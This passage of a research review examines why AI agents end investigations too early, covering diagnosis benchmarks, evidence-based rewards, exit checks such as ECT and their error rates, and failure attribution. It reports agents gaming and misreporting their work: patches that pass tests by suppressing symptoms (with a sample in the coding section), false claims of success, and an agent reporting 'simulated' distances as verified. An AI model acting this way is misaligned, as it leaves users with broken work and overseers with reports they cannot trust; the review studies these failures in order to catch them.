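With $p = 0.9$, it completes four links 66% of the time, and with $p = 0.8$, 41% of the time. These values of $p$ are illustrative, not measured.

The pilot study measured accuracy at one, two and three links from the symptom. If accuracy depended only on whether the agent continued, the one-link result would equal $p$ and predict the other two. The table gives percentages, with the predictions in parentheses.

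| Model | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 89 (77) | 67 (68) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58 | 61 (34) | 28 (20) |
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 6 (14) | 6 (5) |

The predictions are fairly close at three links but not at two. Accuracy for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not fall between one link and two, then dropped sharply. GPT-4o mini lost nearly all its accuracy at the second link. The percentages are consistent with 24 runs per model at one link and 18 at each longer distance. With so few runs, chance could explain these departures from the formula.

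In the main test, accuracy fell almost to zero at five links, although few tasks were that long. An accuracy of 5% at five links would require $p$ to be about 0.55, which would limit accuracy to 55% even at one link. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69% of all tasks, so a single constant $p$ does not describe its results well. Some links are probably much harder than others, and different kinds of fault occur at different distances. An agent can also guess the origin from an error message without following any links, or follow all of them and misread what it finds.

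The location of the wrong answers is better evidence of early stopping. GPT-4o mini answered in every run of one comparison, and its wrong answers typically fell about one link short of the origin. GPT-5 mini named no cause in 60% of its runs but was exactly right in 88% of the others. A tight step limit seems to explain most of its missing answers, because agents allowed 35 steps failed to answer in at most 4% of runs.

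### Training a model to inspect the evidence

For the training experiment, Kwok and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. They first selected the kinds of task on which it often gave correct but unsupported answers. The model then attempted each task 12 times, and each attempt received a reward:

$$R(T) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\bigl(w_c + w_g\,\mathrm{coverage}(T)\bigr) - w_d\,\mathbf{1}[\text{blamed a decoy}].$$

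The weight $w_c$ sets the value of a correct answer, $w_g$ the value of evidence, and $w_d$ the penalty for blaming a decoy. In the exchange-rate case, the agent with full coverage would earn $w_c + w_g$ and the guesser $w_c + w_g/3$. A wrong answer would earn nothing, however thorough the investigation.

The training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of its group and makes the better ones more likely. After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on a separate batch of about 500 attempts.

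| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that were supported | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| All attempts that were correct | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| All attempts that were correct and supported | 24.4% | 34.7% |
| Mean evidence coverage | 82.4% | 86.9% |

After training, the model was more accurate and less likely to guess. It had already inspected most of the evidence path before training, and coverage rose by only 4.5 points, so longer searches probably don't explain the whole gain in accuracy.

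By contrast, training the same model to imitate investigations that inspected the whole path raised accuracy from 23% to 34%, but also raised the share of correct answers that were unsupported from 10% to 39%. The researchers suggest that the short examples taught the model to answer decisively without teaching it to gather evidence on new tasks.

The gains from GRPO also did not clearly extend to the main test. On that test, Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model trained with a related method, went from 58.6% to 60.6% accuracy, while its unsupported share hardly changed (13.3% to 13.0%).

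### Does rewarding only the final answer teach agents to stop early?

If training rewards only the final answer, a lucky guess earns as much as a diagnosis supported by evidence. If each additional search also reduces the reward or might lead the agent away from the right answer, training could favor agents that stop early. This concern predates tool-using agents. In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that feedback on each step of a solution produced better automatic graders than feedback on the final answer.

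*DataTrace* tests this explanation directly, and the result goes against it. On renamed columns, the fault where guessing was most likely, 62% of the base model's correct answers were unsupported. Rewarding only correct answers during training reduced that share to 29%, and adding the evidence reward reduced it to 21%. Most of the improvement therefore came without a reward for evidence. A likely reason is that attempts that inspected the evidence were correct more often, so rewarding correct answers indirectly favored them.

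That can happen only if the model sometimes investigates properly. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, almost never supported its correct answers on renamed columns. Its 12 attempts at a task included no well-supported success to reinforce, and two rounds of training, even with the evidence reward, left its unsupported share essentially unchanged.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the explanation on visual puzzles and simulated search tasks. In one puzzle, an object is hidden under one of four cups. If an agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the object is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. A reward based only on the final answer gives full credit for a correct guess. The paper's alternative reward gives about −7.4 for any guess at this point, right or wrong, and 0 for lifting another cup. The scoring program can do this because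 it has the puzzle's rules and can calculate which answers the evidence still allows.

The table shows the percentage of all runs in which the agent answered before it had sufficient evidence.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | Reward for continuing or stopping according to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69 | 72 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86 | 89 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85 | 85 | 42 |

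Answer-only training did not correct early stopping, though it made it at most slightly worse. The evidence-based reward raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, while the answer-only version of GRPO lowered it by one. Sin and colleagues found that the trained agents' steps were no more informative than before, and that their answers were no more accurate at the same level of evidence. They improved because they continued for longer. This is some of the clearest evidence that better decisions about when to stop can raise accuracy, although the models were small and the puzzles were much simpler than a data pipeline.

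In other experiments, agents stopped searching during answer-only training. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system of several agents that searched for documents to answer questions. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Over the same steps, the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from half to 99%, so the system may have learned to finish reliably by not searching, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) reports a similar "retrieval collapse" in small search agents. To counter this, it adds a separate reward for the share of supporting documents found, so an agent can earn credit for useful evidence even when its answer is wrong.

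Rewarding only the answer can still produce accurate agents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training search agents under the same conditions. The simplest, rewarding only the answer, had the best average accuracy in three of five settings. But in a closer analysis of one model, that method reduced the share of supporting documents the agent found from 41.7% to 37.2%. Another method raised it from 40.0% to 49.6% but was no more accurate.

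Zhao and colleagues also found that training can accidentally reward guesses. The document collection lacked the evidence needed to answer 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory in many cases. Rewarding those answers could teach the model that searching is unnecessary.

An answer-only reward therefore permits early stopping but encourages it only when guesses succeed often enough in the training tasks to compete with proper investigation. These experiments also cannot explain how the habit began, because the models in Sin and colleagues' study were often answering too soon even before the additional training.

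### The limits of a single evidence path

Cloud-OpsBench accepts alternative sets of facts, but *DataTrace* accepts only one evidence path for each task, so a correct answer reached by another valid route can be classed as a lucky guess. The researchers examined the graphs and found that in 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route from symptom to origin and still have coverage below one half. Four of those tasks had only one shortest route, but the accepted evidence combined paths from several symptoms. The researchers did not count how many actual runs were misclassified this way.

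The score can also be too high, because it records which objects an agent inspected, not whether it used them. In a small test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers hid the contents of objects on the accepted path as the agent reached them. Of 17 diagnoses that had been correct and supported, only two changed. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere or not needed it.

These problems matter more when coverage becomes part of a reward. The training reward had no penalty for irrelevant inspections, so an agent could raise its coverage by opening many objects without learning how to investigate. In the pilot study, only about 47% of the objects that agents inspected were on the accepted path. Rewarding precision as well would discourage indiscriminate searching, but it could penalize an agent for checking and ruling out a plausible alternative.

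## Checking the evidence before an agent may stop

Training can make a model less likely to stop early, but the model still decides when to stop. An exit check takes over part of that decision. In August 2026, Liu proposed one called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), in which a conventional program accepts a final answer only if the record of the run supports every part of it. In a live test with 66 chances to stop too soon, agents under ECT never stopped early, while agents under an existing check did so 40 times. Unlike diagnosis, however, Liu's tasks state in advance what an answer must contain.

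### Contract, ledger and certificate

ECT relies on three records. The *task contract* lists the claims an answer must contain and what may count as evidence for each. The *ledger* holds a receipt for every tool result. The software that connects the agent to its tools writes these receipts, so the model cannot create one by saying it looked something up. The agent writes the *certificate*, which lists the receipts behind each claim and any calculation that produced the claimed value.

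When the agent tries to finish, the verifier works through the certificate:

1. Does every claim in the contract have an entry?
2. Is each cited receipt in the ledger, and is it valid?
3. Does the receipt fall within the scope of the claim, for instance the right period?
4. Does repeating the calculation from the receipts give the claimed value?

If any check fails, the answer does not count as complete.

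In an invented example, a user asks for a shop's total refunds in March across three regions. The contract requires a March figure for each region and their sum. The agent's first certificate looks like this:

| Claim | Value | Evidence cited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | Receipt 1: north, March | Accepted |
| South | 80 | Receipt 2: south, March | Accepted |
| East | 50 | Receipt 3: east, February | Rejected: wrong month |
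| Total | 250 | Sum of receipts 1 to 3 | Rejected: rests on receipt 3 |

The addition is correct and the answer looks plausible, so a reviewer who saw only the final text would have no reason to object. After the rejection, the agent queries the eastern region again, this time for March, and gets 45. It submits a total of 245 with the new receipt. All four checks pass and the run ends.

The last check works only for a fixed set of operations that a program can repeat exactly, such as a sum. ECT cannot replay a judgement such as "The order service is only a symptom."

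### Liu's two tests

The static test used recorded runs of synthetic tasks, some clean and some with one of eight deliberate faults. ECT accepted none of 288 faulty runs, while an existing critic, a component that judges whether an agent may stop, accepted 252.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 288 runs come from 36 tasks with eight faults each, and 252 is exactly seven-eighths of 288. The 95% interval for the difference has zero width, so the critic missed seven of the eight faults on every task. The test therefore provides little more information than eight cases would. Liu also chose faults that match the items ECT checks, and the critic decided every case through shortcuts in its code.

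The live test is more informative because the agents could continue after a rejection. It had 576 runs, split among ECT, the critic alone, the critic within its full controller, and a language model that read the full record of each run. The main results come from 22 tasks, each run with three random seeds.

| | ECT | Critic with its controller |
|---|---|---|
| Premature, unsupported stops | 0 of 66 | 40 of 66 |
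| Supported completions | 97 of 132 | 92 of 132 |

The second row is essential because a check that rejected every attempt to stop would also have no premature stops. Liu decided beforehand that ECT would count as no worse if it completed at most 10 percentage points fewer tasks. It completed 3.8 points more, with an interval from 0 to 9.1.

ECT prevented 40 unsupported stops but gained only five supported completions. In most cases where it blocked a bad answer, the agent apparently gave no answer. The agents recovered in 18 of 66 runs, and 17 of those runs ended in a supported completion.

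ECT added an average of 0.90 turns, 4,653 tokens, 2.34 seconds of model time and about a quarter of a cent per run compared with the controller. It added only 0.045 tool calls per run, or roughly one call in every 22 runs. Most of the extra effort evidently went into preparing and revising answers, and very little into searching. That may suit small synthetic tasks, but an agent that has stopped at a symptom usually needs to look somewhere new.

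All of these runs used one model and one set of tools. ECT guarantees only that the recorded results support an answer, and those results may be wrong.

### Stopping too soon or never being allowed to stop

The language model that read the full record allowed 18 of 66 premature stops and told the agent to continue in 21 of 66 runs that had already finished properly.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) defines these as two separate error rates. For an exit check $G$,

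$$\alpha = P(G \text{ accepts} \mid \text{the result is defective}), \qquad \beta = P(G \text{ rejects} \mid \text{the result is sound}).$$

A check can reach $\alpha = 0$ by rejecting everything or $\beta = 0$ by accepting everything, so both rates are needed to judge it. Liu's language-model critic has an $\alpha$ of 27% and a $\beta$ of 32%.

Asking such a critic again does not remove the problem. Suppose that its verdicts were independent and the agent resubmitted the same answer up to three times. A sound answer would fail all three reviews with probability $0.32^3$, or about 3%. A defective answer would get through at least once with probability

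$$1 - (1 - 0.27)^3 \approx 61\%.$$

In practice, repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent, and agents usually revise their work between attempts. Even so, extra reviews that let more finished runs stop also give unfinished runs more chances to pass. A deterministic program such as ECT's verifier avoids this problem because it always gives the same certificate the same verdict.

Two other exit checks rely on very different evidence. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a verifier on simulated customer-service tasks. The verifier used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built a "finish gate" for agents that operate desktop software. The gate receives the task and inspects the saved files without reading the agent's account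 of its work.

| Exit check | Defective results accepted | Sound results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model critic in Liu's test | 18 of 66 (27%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Customer-service verifier | 54 of 137 (39%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| StateAct's finish gate | 68 of 76 (89%) | 1 of 29 (3%) |

(The standards differ. Liu asks whether evidence supports the answer, and the other two ask whether the result is correct.)

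The finish gate almost never rejects correct results, but it catches very few incorrect ones. It is good at finding structural faults, such as when an agent reported importing 14 calendar events but had saved only 8. Most of the incorrect results it accepted contained a wrong value or a reasoning error. The gate did not rely on the agent's account of its work, but it reached the same wrong answer when it interpreted the same source in the same way.

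Which balance is best depends on what each error costs. If a wrong acceptance costs $L$ and a correct result is worth $V$, the customer-service verifier saves $83L$ by rejecting 83 bad results and loses $16V$ by rejecting 16 good ones. It is then worth using, apart from its running cost of under a cent per task, whenever

$$L > \tfrac{16}{83}V \approx 0.19V.$$

This calculation is stricter than the paper's, which still counts a correct result as a success if the verifier rejects it. In customer service, the verifier may also reject an answer too late, after the agent has issued a refund. A diagnostic agent usually only reads data, so rejecting a bad answer before the agent returns it prevents most of the harm.

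*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) reduces false reports of success, but at the expense of completing far fewer tasks. A model first turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a test that a program can run, and the agent may report success only after those tests have run and passed. Over 1,050 runs on programming tasks, false reports of success fell to 0.95%, compared with 25.05% for StateFlow, a similar system without the enforced tests. Goal-Autopilot reported success in 95 runs and was right in 85 of them, while StateFlow reported success in 556 and was right in 293. Another 928 Goal-Autopilot runs stalled, 866 of them after an automatic review rejected the plan before the agent had done anything. This tradeoff might suit an operator who leaves agents unattended overnight, but probably not an engineer trying to restore a system that is down.

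### Who checks, and who writes the requirements

Other exit checks from 2026 help separate the effect of checking an agent's work from the effect of making it continue. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs on seven coding models. Three of the designs rejected the agent's claim that it had finished but did not assess its work, much like the forced rounds in the RCLAgent study. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, these three raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points and cost 60% to 76% more than the plain agent. A separate critic that ran its own checks and told the agent what it found raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost only 13% to 25% more.

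The critic's findings may also need to be binding. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia et al., 2026) planted faults in 1,800 coding runs per condition and counted the runs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. There were 31 such runs in a plain loop, 14 with an added reviewer, and 2 when the agent could not proceed until it met the review requirements. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) applies a similar rule throughout a task. A read-only auditor inspects the environment after each piece of work, and only what it confirms can count toward completion. With one model, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 69.7% to 77.2%, though the system also divided the task into smaller parts with fresh contexts.

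All of these systems depend on having the right requirements. Liu notes that if a contract leaves something out, the verifier will accept an incomplete answer. Goal-Autopilot had this problem because a model wrote its tests. One goal required a program to refuse several kinds of unsafe file path, including absolute paths and symbolic links. A weak model reduced this to a single test for an error, and the agent passed it with a one-line check.

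Model-written requirements can also reject good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well models write programs that check agents' work. Programs that rejected every submission for a task, good or bad, caused 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. A developer could catch many of these programs by first running them on an answer known to be good. In diagnosis, that answer could come from a past incident with a confirmed cause.

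### What changes in a diagnosis

The refunds contract can list its three regions because they are in the question. An investigator starts with an error page and does not know which component is at fault, so nobody can list the evidence for that component in advance. Wang and colleagues built evidence graphs for Cloud-OpsBench that are close to contracts, but they already knew the fault when they built them.

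In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first tried a proof-like standard of completion for real incidents, but abandoned it as too rigid because production failures often have overlapping symptoms and several partly compatible explanations. Their replacement keeps a set of competing hypotheses and divides each into claims that specialist agents judge as supported, contradicted or undecided. A run can end as resolved, provisionally resolved, or stalled, in which case it reports the remaining alternatives and a recommended next check. While useful checks remain, the run's status is "need more evidence".

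Before it marks a case as resolved, JustDiag looks at the share of the leading hypothesis's claims that have received a judgement:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h) = \frac{\text{claims under } h \text{ with at least one judgement}}{\text{all claims under } h}.$$

An "undecided" verdict counts toward this share, so full coverage does not imply full support. The system therefore also checks for unresolved conflicts and missing evidence.

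JustDiag's answers scored 57.7 on 66 incidents from a large data center, compared with 51.0 for the same system without these records. A language model scored each answer against an engineer's account. JustDiag completed fewer cases (62 rather than 65) and made more tool calls per incident (33.7 rather than 23.5). In one stalled case, a surge of connections had overloaded a machine and also disturbed its storage. The simpler system named the disk as the cause. JustDiag favored an application overwhelmed by connections, but kept the storage explanation open and identified the check that would distinguish the two.

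It is unclear how much of the gain came from stricter stopping. When the researchers removed the coverage requirement in a test on ten incidents, the answer score went from 53.6 to 54.1. Ten incidents are too few to be conclusive, but the test provided no evidence that this part of the exit check improved the answers.

Meta's diagnostic system, Diviner, also reviews a conclusion before the investigation may end. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diviner* that diagnosis lacks the repeatable test that coding agents can use. Diviner's reviewer compares a proposed conclusion with the cited evidence and returns unsupported claims as questions for further investigation. To prevent a strict reviewer from holding an investigation open forever, the system limits the number of rounds, then gives a partial assessment that states its gaps.

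### A possible contract for diagnosis

A contract could still be written before the incident if its requirements depended on whichever component the agent accuses. The following version is an inference from the failures on ITBench, OpenRCA and Cloud-OpsBench, and not a tested design. To blame a component, the agent would have to cite:

1. a reading that shows what went wrong inside the component, and when;
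2. a reading from the incident period for every service that the component relies on;
3. a reading from the same period for every service that calls it;
4. for each of these neighbors that is in trouble, evidence that the accused component caused the trouble and not the reverse.

In the shop example, an agent that blamed the order service would have to produce a reading from the inventory service. That reading would show stock checks taking eight seconds, which the agent could not easily explain as an effect of the order service. If it then blamed the inventory service, the program would make a new list for that component. The third requirement covers cases like the flash sale, where the database failed because of extra load from its callers. EoG already enforces something similar, since its controller normally ends a search only when no component is waiting for a visit.

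The contract would also need rules for queries that return nothing. In Diviner, an empty result from a successful query can count as evidence, but only for the component and period the query covered. A timeout or refused query does not count. Even a valid empty result can mislead, because a service that receives no requests logs no errors. The contract should therefore require a positive sign of health, such as requests completed at the normal rate.

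Some diagnoses need their own requirements. For a mismatch like the one caused by the misplaced underscore on Cloud-OpsBench, a rule could require the agent to read both the selector and the pods' labels.

A program could enforce the first three requirements by checking for valid receipts. The fourth needs judgement, which brings back the errors of a language-model critic. The dependency graph must also be nearly complete, since the program cannot require a reading from a neighbor missing from the graph. A component with 30 neighbors would need at least 30 readings, most of them normal. Unless a program gathered and condensed these readings, the contract would make evidence dilution more likely.

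Based on a rough estimate from the Cloud-OpsBench results, a check that required complete evidence would have rejected 61% of GPT-5's answers on Online Boutique (28% wrong and 33% right). Rejecting the right answers is proper by Liu's standard, because the evidence was missing, but it would delay an engineer waiting for an answer.

The check would pay for itself if

$$28L > 33D,$$

where $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis and $D$ is the cost of delaying a right one. When one more command would complete the evidence, as with the pods' labels, $D$ is tiny. It becomes large if the agent cannot find the missing evidence and the run stalls.

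Of Qwen3-14B's answers on TrainTicket, 57% were wrong and had incomplete evidence. The same check would have blocked these, along with only 4% that were right. But it would have accepted another 18% that were wrong despite complete evidence.

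## Early stopping in coding, research and other long tasks

Exit checks are hard to write for a diagnosis because nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter. They are easier to write for some other long tasks. A coding agent can usually run tests, and an agent following a fixed procedure can check off its steps, but an agent searching the web has to judge for itself when it has read enough.

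### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in controlled steps to find where agents break down. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. For the websites and the operating system, they started from tasks that GPT-5 mini had solved in a trial run. They then inserted steps that no solution could skip, or joined several tasks into one. Most of HORIZON tests single agents, but the database tasks use a three-component pipeline.

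GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36% of 3,132 runs. Their success rates usually held steady as tasks got slightly longer, then fell sharply. On the robot tasks, GPT-5 mini's success rate dropped from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7%. If these lengths correspond to one, two, three and four subtasks, and each subtask had an independent 93% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 75%. The longer tasks must therefore have been harder for some reason besides having more subtasks that could fail.

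A language model then labelled the causes of the 1,995 failed runs. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or taking steps in the wrong order, were the most common cause, accounting for 65% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Memory limits, where earlier information no longer fit in the context, caused 18% of GPT-5 mini's failures but only 2% of Claude's. Claude more often mishandled something in its environment, such as a command that had silently failed (33%), or misunderstood its instructions (17%). These percentages are approximate because the paper's breakdowns by model and by domain do not add up to the same totals.

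HORIZON has no separate category for early stopping. It classifies a web agent's stopping before it reaches a clear goal as a planning error, premature termination of a complex task as a false assumption, and mistaking partial success for complete success as a misunderstanding of the instructions. The results therefore give no rate for early stopping, and the large share of planning errors can't be used as one.

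One of the published runs shows the pattern. An agent had to work with the files in a directory and saved their names to a new file, so the command printed nothing on the screen. The agent created another directory and then answered "0", apparently taking the blank screen to mean that no files existed. It could have checked by opening the list it had just saved.

In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) counted early stopping separately. They read 523 runs of agents from three company workflows, for customer service, data analysis and document processing. Premature termination made up 5% of the failures, compared with 22% for wrong tool parameters and 18% for choosing the wrong tool. These were single agents, and their workflows averaged only four to six steps. Early stopping is probably rarer in such work than in diagnosis because the expected steps are largely known, so an agent has less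 need to judge when it has finished.

### Patches that satisfy the tests

A test suite gives a coding agent an external signal for when to stop, which diagnosis tasks lack, but the signal covers only what the tests check. If they check only for a symptom, the agent can pass them by removing the symptom without fixing its cause.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to get rid of the error page in the shop example, and the only test checks that the product page loads. The agent could write this:

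```
def in_stock(item):
    try:
        return inventory.count(item) > 0
    except TimeoutError:
        return False
```

The page now loads and the test passes. But the inventory service still has only two database connections, so stock checks still time out, and the shop lists the affected products as sold out. The fault is now harder to find because the error that pointed to it is gone.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) calls patches like this "symptom suppression". It lists common techniques, including catching exceptions, silencing warnings and replacing one type of error with another. The researchers have a model write such patches on purpose, as one of four kinds of plausible but incorrect fix, to strengthen the tests that should reject them.

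A patch can also be incomplete without hiding anything. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library with a class for permutations. Calculations with a programmer's specialized version of that class returned ordinary permutations, because an internal method always created the ordinary kind. A coding agent changed the main constructor but did not change the internal method. Its patch passed the original tests, which covered common ways of constructing a permutation, but failed once the suite included tests of operations on the specialized version.

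*OmniCode* (2026), a coding benchmark, has one failure category for changes that target the wrong component or a symptom, and another for fixes that reach only some of the affected code, such as correcting JSON output but not XML.

*AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) gives some idea of how often a narrow exit check would accept incorrect patches. The researchers ran each patch by SpecRover, a coding agent, on inputs that should trigger the reported bug. At least 51 of 245 incorrect patches (21%) passed, because the check looked only for that bug. Regression tests, which confirm that existing behavior still works, might have caught 11 of the 51. The check also rejected 19 of 151 correct patches (13%).

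An agent can reach a correct patch through a poor process, which *AgentLens* calls a Lucky Pass. The paper examined runs from OpenHands, working as a single agent with eight different models on 47 bug-fixing tasks. To score a run, a program merged the other successful runs of the same task into a graph of known good routes. It then compared the run with the graph and checked whether the agent had moved sensibly from exploring to editing to testing. The program rated 20% of the passing runs "Ideal", 69% "Solid", and the rest, about a tenth, Lucky.

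The Lucky category includes runs that skipped verification, which resembles premature termination, but it also includes runs that retried blindly or repeatedly broke and repaired the same code, and those agents did not stop early. The rate of unverified stops could also be higher than the Lucky share. The graph consists of runs that passed, so if most of them skipped a useful check, skipping it looks normal. The graph could also include incorrect patches that passed because the test suite was incomplete.

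A depth requirement could work better for coding agents than it did on ITBench, because they can test an explanation by running the code. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) forbids any edit until the agent can explain the whole chain from cause to symptom. The agent must then predict which inputs will fail and which will pass, and run the code to check. In the shop example, an agent that blamed the order service could predict that stock checks would be fast if it called the inventory service directly. The checks would still take eight seconds, which would show that the explanation was wrong. An agent that works from recorded incident data can check a prediction only if the data include the result.

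### How many searches are enough?

Web search has no equivalent of a test suite. *AutoSearch* (2026) varied how many searches Qwen2.5-14B was told to make before answering. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, one search gave nearly the best accuracy. On Bamboogle, whose questions usually require linking two facts, accuracy rose up to three searches and then fell.

A rule requiring three searches would therefore have helped with the harder questions and wasted two searches on most of the easy ones. A rule requiring six would probably have done harm. In the forced-rounds experiment with the plain diagnostic agent, by contrast, accuracy rose throughout. The difference makes sense because an incident can involve dozens of services with several kinds of data each, so useful evidence takes longer to run out.

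Stronger search agents often have the opposite problem and search for too long. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. People had judged which documents were relevant to each question, so the researchers could tell what each search contributed. Accuracy depended more on how much of the relevant evidence an agent found in total than on how many searches it made. The agents often found useful evidence early, then kept searching and found little more. They evidently had trouble recognizing when they had enough, and an agent that stops too soon gets the same judgement wrong.

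That judgement is especially hard when a question asks for a complete list. An agent that has found eight matching companies cannot tell from those eight whether a ninth exists. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for such questions, suggests that knowing when to stop may be the most important skill that research agents need to develop.

An agent can also settle on an idea too early and still run for a long time. *TreeSeeker* (2026) describes how an agent that follows a single line of search may keep building on weak evidence instead of switching to an alternative. Requiring a minimum number of searches would not help here, since the agent could use them all on the same idea.

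In open-ended research, where the agent proposes and tests its own ideas, stopping early is a more obvious problem. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) added an outer loop that could prevent the agent from finishing. In one run, the agent tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within random noise of the baseline, and the loop made it continue. In another run, the extra work produced nothing better and the agent kept the baseline as its answer, which is reasonable because sometimes there is no improvement to find.

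Before building the loop, the researchers tried adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked the agent to borrow ideas from other fields. The agent combined several ideas sooner but still stopped after one shallow pass, with no better results. This is only weak evidence that prompts cannot prevent early stopping, because the paragraph did not ask the agent to keep going.

### Finding the first mistake in a failed run

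When an agent fails, someone may need to diagnose the agent itself. The record of its run contains a symptom, the step where the failure appeared, and an origin, the step where something first went wrong. A model reading the record can confuse the two.

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 could find the step that caused a failure in 550 synthetic records of teams of agents. Each record had 8 to 15 actions and one planted mistake. GPT-4 received the whole record in a single prompt, which also identified the step where the failure appeared, and had to name the step that caused it. It was right 68.5% of the time. In 82 of its 173 wrong answers (47.4%), it chose the step where the failure appeared. The records averaged about 11 steps, so a model choosing wrong answers at random would have picked that step only about 10% of the time.

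In one record, a coding agent typed "=" where the program needed "==", and a reviewing agent approved the code. The test run then stopped with a syntax error, and GPT-4 attributed the failure to the test run.

GPT-4 was given the entire record, so it could not have stopped searching too soon. The result agrees with the study by Riddell and colleagues, where models that gave a single answer, without any loop, also mistook symptoms for causes. It may exaggerate the problem for current models, because the version of GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the prompt allowed it to write only a step number, which left it no room to work through the causal chain.

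Wang's alternative is a program that follows the links between actions back from the failure and ranks the steps it reaches, without using a language model. It ranked the right step first in 94.9% of records, but its ranking depends mostly on a step's position in the run, and ranking by position alone was right in 87.3%. Since 60% of the planted mistakes were at step 2 or 3, the program's accuracy may mainly reflect where the mistakes were placed. Wang argues that early decisions shape everything after them in real systems too, which is plausible but needs testing on real failures.

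Guo and colleagues studied the same problem in their company workflows, which provides stronger evidence because the agents were doing realistic work. GPT-4o scored every step of a run, and a program linked each step to the earlier steps whose output it had used. When a step scored badly, the program checked the steps directly before it. If any of those had also scored badly, it traced the fault to the worst one. The system found the right cause in 72% of cases with these links, compared with 38% when it judged each step in isolation. Human experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

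The researchers then tried searching further back. The table gives percentages for three ways of assigning blame.

| Where the program looks | Correct cause | False blame |
|---|---|---|
| Steps directly before the failing one | 72 | 6 |
| Earlier steps, weighted by the strength of each link | 73 | 9 |
| The whole chain of earlier steps | 75 | 14 |

Searching the whole chain raised accuracy by three points and more than doubled the rate of false blame. The gain could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval around the 72% runs from 64% to 79%. The extra false blame fell on distant steps, which may have gone badly without affecting the outcome because a later step corrected for them. Engineers who used the system said they lost more time chasing false leads three steps back than they saved from the extra correct answers.

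The shorter search also makes wrong attributions, and in a third of them the true cause was at least three steps back. A better rule might continue along the chain only while each step's bad output demonstrably damaged the next step. Picking the worst step anywhere in the chain skips that test, as does blaming the deepest failing service in a diagnosis.

### Runs that the model did not end

A run can finish early for reasons other than the model deciding to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 95 failures of multi-agent systems. Most came from Who&When, a public collection in which people had labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Who&When's hand-crafted part contains 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator agent directs several others.

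A text search showed that 26 of those 58 runs (45%) ended in a crash after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the harness (the program around the models) then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In the collection, 21 of these 25 failures are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web.

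A researcher who looked only at where these runs ended could easily classify the crashes as premature termination, but no prompt, training reward or depth requirement would have prevented them. Checking for crashes is worthwhile in any study of early stopping, and it is simple when the program logs why each run ended.

For the rest of the review, Claude read each of the 95 runs and filled in a detailed form. It labeled 22 runs (23%) as premature termination, 44 as incorrect verification and 33 as repeating steps. A run could have several labels, and some of the 22 may be content-filter crashes. The mistakes that led to these 22 endings included bad plans, invented facts and faulty tools. Making the agents continue would not by itself have corrected a bad plan.

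The agents often didn't need to search more. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents sometimes changed their plans after noticing a problem, but none of these changes fully removed the original error.

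These figures need a human check because no person independently repeated Claude's labelling, and Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes contradictory evidence easier to spot. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the first mistake within one step of the collection's human label. Claude and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions, so some of the differences are legitimate. The crash count does not depend on Claude's judgement. It is unclear how far the results apply to single agents, since some failures came from one agent giving another a garbled version of the task.

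### When stopping sooner is better

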